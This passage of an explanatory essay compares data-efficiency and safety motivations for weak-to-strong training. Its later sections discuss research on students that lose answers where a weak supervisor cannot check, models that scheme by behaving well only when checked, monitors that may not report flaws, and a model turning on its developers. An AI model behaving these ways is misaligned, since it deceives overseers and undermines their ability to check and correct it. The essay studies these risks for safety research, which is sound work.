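
For most companies, this option makes weak teachers unnecessary. If a GPT-5.2 label costs a tenth of a cent, the shop would save at most $100 by labeling 100,000 reviews with its small model instead, and the labels would be worse. A developer training the most capable model available doesn't have this option, because no stronger teacher exists.

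The last alternative is to buy more clean labels. In Mallen and Belrose's table, only the largest budget, which paid for thousands of clean labels, reached 87%. Clean labels also have diminishing returns. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), doubling the number of human labels for environmental images from 703 to 1,405 raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.0%, but doubling it from 7,025 to 14,049 raised accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.0%. Each label took a person about eight seconds. At that speed, a thousand labels take a little over two hours, so the task may not need a teacher at all.

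### Buying clean labels only where they are needed

A developer can also combine the options by sending each example to the cheapest labeller that can handle it. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a system that accepts a cheap label when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise asks an expert. If the small model's labels cost 0.01 units and the staff handle the 30% of reviews about which it is least certain, the average cost is

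$$0.7\times0.01+0.3\times1=0.307$$

units per review, a saving of about 69%. In the video-checking system, *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* reports savings of 25% to 79%, depending on the type of content, from dividing the work between people and a local model.

A large model can take the expert's place. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), several small models label each example, and a large one checks the examples they disagree on. The small models then train on the corrected examples. This cost 74% less than having GPT-3.5-turbo label everything, and the labels were more accurate. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, so the saving may differ today. Both systems have the same weakness as confidence filters, because an expert never sees a review that the small model mislabels with full confidence.

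Besides training labels, the shop needs separate labels to find out which model is best. It could have three employees label each of 500 reviews and take the majority vote, or have one employee label each of 1,500. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for identifying the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget, collecting one noisy label per example works better than collecting several labels each for fewer examples.

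## How does the data-efficiency motivation relate to the safety motivation?

So far, the shop could always get a clean label by having an employee read the review. Doing this for every review costs too much, but the shop can still label 1,000 of them to test whether the large model has improved. The safety motivation concerns tasks for which people can neither produce clean labels nor run such a test. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its users could not reliably judge whether the code follows their instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

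Suppose the shop has such a model write its payment system and wants to train a classifier to flag unsafe code. The shop's programmers can label samples of the code, but they miss subtle flaws, so they are now the weak teacher. The table compares this project with sorting reviews.

| | Sorting reviews (data efficiency) | Judging advanced code (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer buy clean labels? | Yes, at a known price | At a very high price, or not at all |
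| Can the developer check the result? | Yes, with a clean test set | Only indirectly |
| What is the aim? | Higher accuracy | Behaviour that people would endorse if they understood it |
| Who makes the labelling errors? | A small model | People, perhaps with help from AI |
| Might the student mislead its supervisor? | There is little reason to expect it | Possibly |

### Success without an answer key

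*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk by Jan Leike, a co-author of the original weak-to-strong experiment, covers how to check a model's work on hard tasks. Researchers usually run the model's code and see what happens, or hire someone more expert than the original labellers. But nobody would want to carry out an AI agent's plan to find out whether it harms people, and for hard enough tasks there is no better expert to hire.

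Leike therefore suggests planting errors. If a programmer inserts a flaw into code, the altered version is most likely worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. The shop could measure how many planted flaws its classifier finds. This would be weak evidence of whether the classifier finds flaws that the programmers would never think of planting, and Leike warns that realistic flaws are difficult to make. He also proposes training models to insert flaws that are as severe and as hard to notice as possible.

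The aim is also harder to define. Employees who disagree about a review can settle on a rule and define accuracy as agreement with it, but nobody can write such a rule for code they don't understand. Burns and colleagues have to assume that a strong model has concepts such as honesty, in a form people would endorse if they understood everything the model did. They also assume these concepts come naturally enough to the model for weak labels to elicit them.

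In the best case, developers would use a classifier trained on weak labels as a reward model, but a policy could then learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train a policy against them.

A small model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. Leike describes the comparison as reasoning by analogy, not proof, but he reports one encouraging result. His former team at OpenAI trained one model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model could check, and another to produce wrong solutions that the small model would accept. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained only for correct answers, people's accuracy fell. At least for simple mathematics, then, making solutions easier for a small model to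 check also made them easier for people to check. The experiment did not compare the mistakes that small models and people make when they label data. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the comparison more directly by having schoolchildren label data for a strong model.

### Oversight as a question of cost

An expert with enough time could audit most code, but a developer cannot afford to fully audit everything a model does. Methods that help people supervise AI systems in such situations are called scalable oversight. Mallen and Belrose treat scalable oversight as the problem of reducing the cost of high-quality supervision, following Amodei and colleagues (2016) and Shlegeris (2024).

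Suppose the shop's model makes 10,000 changes to the payment system, and an expert needs two working days to audit one. At $111 an hour, an audit costs about $1,800, and auditing every change would cost almost $18 million. A budget of $100,000 pays for about five minutes of the expert's time per change, so any flaw that takes longer to find will probably get through. Alternatively, the shop can spend the same money on 56 full audits and use them, together with many cheaper and less reliable labels, to train a classifier that checks all 10,000 changes.

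On this view, the number of clean labels a model needs affects safety as well as cost. The shop can supervise its model if 56 audits are enough to train a good classifier, but not if training one takes 5,000. The mixtures of weak and clean labels in the previous section address the same problem.

Another reason to expect the two motivations to overlap, according to Burns and colleagues, is that success would be useful before superhuman models exist. If developers could train GPT-4 to follow instructions using only labels from a GPT-3-level model, they would save a great deal of human labour. If the findings never helped with current models, Burns and colleagues would take that as evidence that the research was on the wrong track.

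However, they also warn that alignment researchers often prioritise usefulness today over resemblance to the future problem. For example, prompting takes few resources, but Burns and colleagues prefer to study fine-tuning because they think a prompt encourages a model to continue the text as a person plausibly would, while fine-tuning encourages it to output the knowledge it has, however it acquired it. Mallen and Belrose also expect prompting to generalise less well to tasks that don't resemble pretraining text. The method that makes the best use of limited resources today may therefore be less informative to study for safety.

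The argument from cost is also limited because it assumes that an audit gives the right answer if the developer pays for enough of it. If finding a subtle flaw would take more than the project's whole budget, the developer is in the same position as if nobody could find it, and no mixture of labels will include a correct one.

### Students that can predict their supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, one of which they call imitation saliency. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small models.

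Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student imitating its teacher imperfectly, as EleutherAI points out. The original results were reassuring because larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But the trend might reverse if the teachers were people.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could match every training label by copying. They added a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The student's own knowledge had not changed, so the drop shows that an easy way to imitate the teacher can almost completely hide that knowledge.

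In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of errors in the labels. They trained simple classifiers, as teachers and students, on one model's internal representation of science questions. The teachers used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They found similar differences when they fine-tuned whole language models. For example, when all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

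A student can probably learn the programmers' mistakes. If the programmers tend to approve neatly written code, a model that has read years of discussions between programmers can predict their approval very well. Training may then produce a classifier that predicts whether a programmer would approve the code instead of whether the code is safe. Burns and colleagues call this failure the human simulator, a term they take from Christiano and colleagues (2022).

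### Knowledge that people have already written down

Burns and colleagues call the other difference pretraining leakage. Their student models' pretraining data probably included questions and answers similar to those in the tests, which may have made the ability easy to elicit. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. It could come from reinforcement learning, for instance, and weak labels might be less effective at eliciting it.

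Leakage helps the shop. Its large model was probably trained on millions of reviews, and the shop has no reason to care whether training on the labels added new knowledge or brought out what the model had already learned. For someone studying safety, that earlier exposure to reviews makes a good result less informative.

The experiment with AlexNet and the DINO models avoided this kind of leakage, but it used ordinary categories such as animals and household objects. People can recognise those, so the experiment did not test knowledge that people lack.

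Both differences probably make the published results look better than they would for superhuman models, but neither gives the shop a reason to doubt a good score on its clean test set.

### Can a student deceive a weak supervisor?

Burns and colleagues also assume that pretrained models do not have long-term goals of their own, and so will not deliberately deceive their supervisors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for something like deception in a case where the student has two conflicting aims. The main aim was to recognise the less harmful of two responses. They trained a weak teacher on 4,000 clean examples and had it label another 4,000 for a stronger student. They then trained the student in three ways:

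- **No conflict.** The student learns only from the teacher's labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student favours the harmful response, an additional loss term rewards it for doing so.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also learns from 4,000 examples of which response is more helpful, and the helpful response is sometimes the more harmful one.

A conflicting aim makes the student get some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues asked whether these lost answers were ones that the teacher could have checked. They counted a model as knowing an answer if a version of it trained on clean labels gave the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. Their deception score is

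$$\frac{\text{lost answers that the student knows and the teacher does not}}{\text{all lost answers}}.$$

Yang and colleagues argue that a student should first lose answers it is unsure of, so any score above zero is a warning sign. With GPT-2 and OPT models, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. Scores rose with stronger students and fell with stronger teachers. The same pattern appeared with Mistral-7B and with a training method that showed the student only which response the teacher preferred, not the teacher's probabilities.

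They suggest that the student perceives what the teacher doesn't know and gives up accuracy there. However, the training loss can produce this pattern without any such perception. In the explicit version, let *p* be the teacher's probability for the harmless response and *α* the weight of the conflicting term. If the student currently favours the harmful response, the combined loss pulls its probability for the harmless one towards

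$$q=\frac{p}{1+\alpha}.$$

Yang and colleagues set *α* to 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, *q* is 0.6, so training moves the student back to the harmless response. If the teacher's probability is 0.6, *q* is 0.4, and the student continues to favour the harmful one. The dividing line is 0.75, which is also the threshold below which Yang and colleagues say the teacher does not know the answer. The student therefore follows the conflicting aim where the teacher's labels are least confident, regardless of what it has learned about its teacher.

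This calculation treats each example separately and does not cover the training method that doesn't use probabilities. A similar explanation is possible for that method, because the teacher's preferences are wrong more often on questions outside its knowledge, so on average they counteract the other aim less on those questions.

Yang and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that a stronger student has more correct answers to lose because it knows more that the teacher doesn't. With GPT-2-XL as the teacher, they found that the deception score grew faster than the share of questions that only the student could answer, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. This is evidence against the simpler explanation, but not against the explanation that uncertain labels influence the student less.

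They also tried training the student only on labels that were both correct and confident. This did not reduce the deception score, which they took as a sign of a deeper mechanism. But removing the uncertain labels leaves nothing to oppose the conflicting aim on those questions, so the result is unsurprising if the score depends on that opposition. Bootstrapping with a model of intermediate size consistently lowered the score but did not bring it close to zero.

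The researchers also looked for deception without any conflicting aim, and again found higher scores for stronger students. They say they cannot distinguish this result from students simply learning the teacher's wrong labels.

The experiments are therefore poor evidence that students intend to deceive anyone. But they show that a second training aim can do much of its damage where the supervisor cannot notice it, which would be dangerous for the shop's programmers even if the model had no intentions. A developer with clean test labels could measure the damage, as Yang and colleagues did.

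### Would better elicitation prevent deception?

A model that deliberately behaves well when it expects to be checked would be a different problem. The usual term for this is scheming. Leike argues that methods for getting the most out of a model would still solve much of it, and gives three reasons:

- Developers use models to score and monitor other models. If producing hidden flaws is harder than detecting them, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch an agent of similar size.
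- A model that puts all its ability into the assigned task has none left for plotting. Leike concedes that a model could behave well on nearly every task and turn on its developers in a rare one, but even then it would have to spend some effort each time on deciding whether to act.
- Researchers could deliberately train a model to deceive as well as it can, and use it to test their defences.

If Leike is right, a method that a company develops to save on labels could also make its monitors more reliable. His first reason depends on the monitor reporting what it finds. A monitor trained on weak labels might have learned to predict human approval, or might be scheming too, and nobody could tell this from its accuracy on tasks that people can check.

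### Combining weak labels with better supervision

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the labels are poor and tries to get a good student from them. Most work on scalable oversight tries to improve the labels, often by giving the human supervisor help from AI. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that researchers should treat these as a single field, combine the methods freely and compare them with each other. They describe two combinations:

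- A person compares two responses after asking the model to criticise both of them. The developer then trains a reward model on the comparisons about which the person was confident, or on all of them with a loss that encourages confidence.
- A person splits a task into parts and delegates them to a weaker model. A stronger model learns to imitate the whole arrangement, with random noise added to the labels so that it is less likely to learn a mere simulation of its supervisors.

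An experiment by Burns and colleagues casts some doubt on the value of the noise. They added random errors to labels from a teacher that the student could copy exactly. The student reached roughly the accuracy that the teacher's labels had before the noise was added, so it had filtered out the added errors and kept the teacher's own.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose supervising models in difficult fields where people can already judge the results, such as cryptography, and relying on the training to carry over to AI safety research. They expect models to generalise more easily from one hard subject to another than from easy questions to hard ones. Developers could also test the method in the field where they have clean labels, using the models they plan to deploy.

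This plan could fail if a scheming model tells the two fields apart and behaves well only in the one that people can judge. To prepare for this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one team modify the strong model to make it try to undermine the training method, while another team has to show that the method still works. They think this test may be too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods, especially those that examine a model's internal activity, because the first team can alter that activity more thoroughly than a scheming model could. They conclude that it is unclear how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but they don't consider this fatal.

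Leike takes a similar view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He expects developers to use both approaches, for example by having people compare responses with AI assistance and then using weak-to-strong methods to train a reward model on their judgements. But he objects to relying on generalization alone for tasks that nobody can evaluate, which he calls a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them.

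Leike suggests two uses of weak-to-strong methods that avoid the leap. Developers could train their main model by another method, then use weak-to-strong methods to train a copy on human labels and compare the two models' claims. Each additional check makes it harder for a model to lie consistently, although a capable enough model could still pass them all. Developers could also use weak-to-strong methods to reduce the number of labels that scalable oversight requires, so that greater data efficiency would also help with safety.

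Both Leike and Burns et al. hope to align one moderately superhuman model well enough for it to do alignment research, and then have it work on aligning its successors. They don't expect weak labels to control arbitrarily capable systems. Anthropic has begun to test part of this idea by asking a weaker Claude model to correct alignment failures in more powerful ones. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, Claude developed training methods that closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on measures of deceptive behaviour, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced safety researchers. In these tests the supervisor designs the training instead of only labelling examples, so the results provide little evidence about how well a student generalises from wrong labels.

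### Does this research mainly advance capabilities?

A method that gets better performance from poor labels makes a model more useful, whether or not it makes the model safer. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises this objection to scalable oversight, and the objection applies at least as well to weak-to-strong training. The post argues that developers should concentrate on making AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge without help from other AI systems, rather than build systems for tasks that people cannot competently judge, such as running a company. If they did, research on supervising superhuman work would look mostly like capabilities research.

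The post's main concern is circularity. If a system is safe because a safe assistant helped supervise it, someone first has to build a safe assistant. The same problem affects any chain in which each model labels data for the next.

One commenter replies that the danger comes mainly from building such capable models at all, which developers are already doing. Even if safety researchers leave the hard tasks alone, companies will still train these models on results that are easy to measure, and the models may learn to manipulate the measurements. The commenter would rather see people stop building larger models than stop learning how to supervise them. The post's author answers that the two restrictions are compatible, since both depend on people taking the risk seriously enough to coordinate.

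Another commenter thinks companies will work on superhuman supervision anyway once it becomes practical, because they profit from it. On this view, safety researchers should concentrate on supervising judgements about human values, such as what is good for people's wellbeing.

The objection gets stronger the more the two motivations overlap. If weak labels save ordinary developers money, those developers will improve the methods without encouragement from safety researchers. They have much less reason to study what happens when a student can predict human mistakes, knows things that appear in no text, or tries to undermine its training, because none of these problems lowers a score on a clean test set.

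Avoiding the overlap entirely would also be hard. According to the post, making AI safe at simple tasks will probably require models to learn from fewer examples, since there isn't enough human labour to provide all the labels. Another commenter points out that this would advance capabilities too.

### What existing findings show for each motivation

Projects such as Noisy Student are good evidence for data efficiency, since the developers measured real improvements on clean test sets. They are weak evidence for safety because most kept clean labels in the training data, and they dealt with photographs, speech and other material that people can judge. They do show that a student can outperform its teacher outside specially designed experiments.

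Mallen and Belrose's results on mixing weak and clean labels help an ordinary developer decide how to divide a budget between them. The results matter for safety if experts can produce a few correct labels at great expense, as in the shop's 56 audits. They don't apply if no expert can produce a correct label. The exact proportions probably won't carry over, because the prices were invented and the questions were familiar.

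Trust functions, which filter a weak teacher's labels, must be trained on clean labels from another dataset. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend this requirement by pointing out that labels are plentiful for some tasks and scarce for related ones. In one test, they trained a trust function on MATH, where correct answers are easy to obtain, and used it to select a weak teacher's answers to a different set of problems. They trained students on the selected answers and tested them on AIME competition problems, of which the teacher solved only 4.3%.

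| | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| Clean labels | 22.9% | 27.4% |

This result is impressive for data efficiency, although random weak labels already produced most of the gain. It is also encouraging for safety, because the teacher was very weak and the filter carried over from problems with plentiful labels to new ones. But people know the answers to all of these problems. A filter for the shop's payment system would have to learn from code that the programmers can judge and then work on code that they can't. If their labels contained systematic mistakes, the filter could learn to select whatever they would approve. Trust functions also worked poorly when the format of the task changed, and going from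 short exercises to a million lines of code would be a large change.

The method that recovered most of the performance gap on small open models did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Developers who want to save on labels therefore have a reason to test a method on the model they plan to train before relying on it. Anthropic notes that it tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so better methods may still work.

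The implications for safety are less direct. Anthropic's test used people's preferences about which response was more helpful, which people can usually judge. Even a large improvement would not have shown whether the method works on tasks people can't judge. Anthropic hopes eventually to use weak-to-strong methods to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project, for which there is no simple score. To check whether that training had worked, Anthropic would need evidence other than agreement with human labellers, such as whether the model notices flaws deliberately put into a plan.
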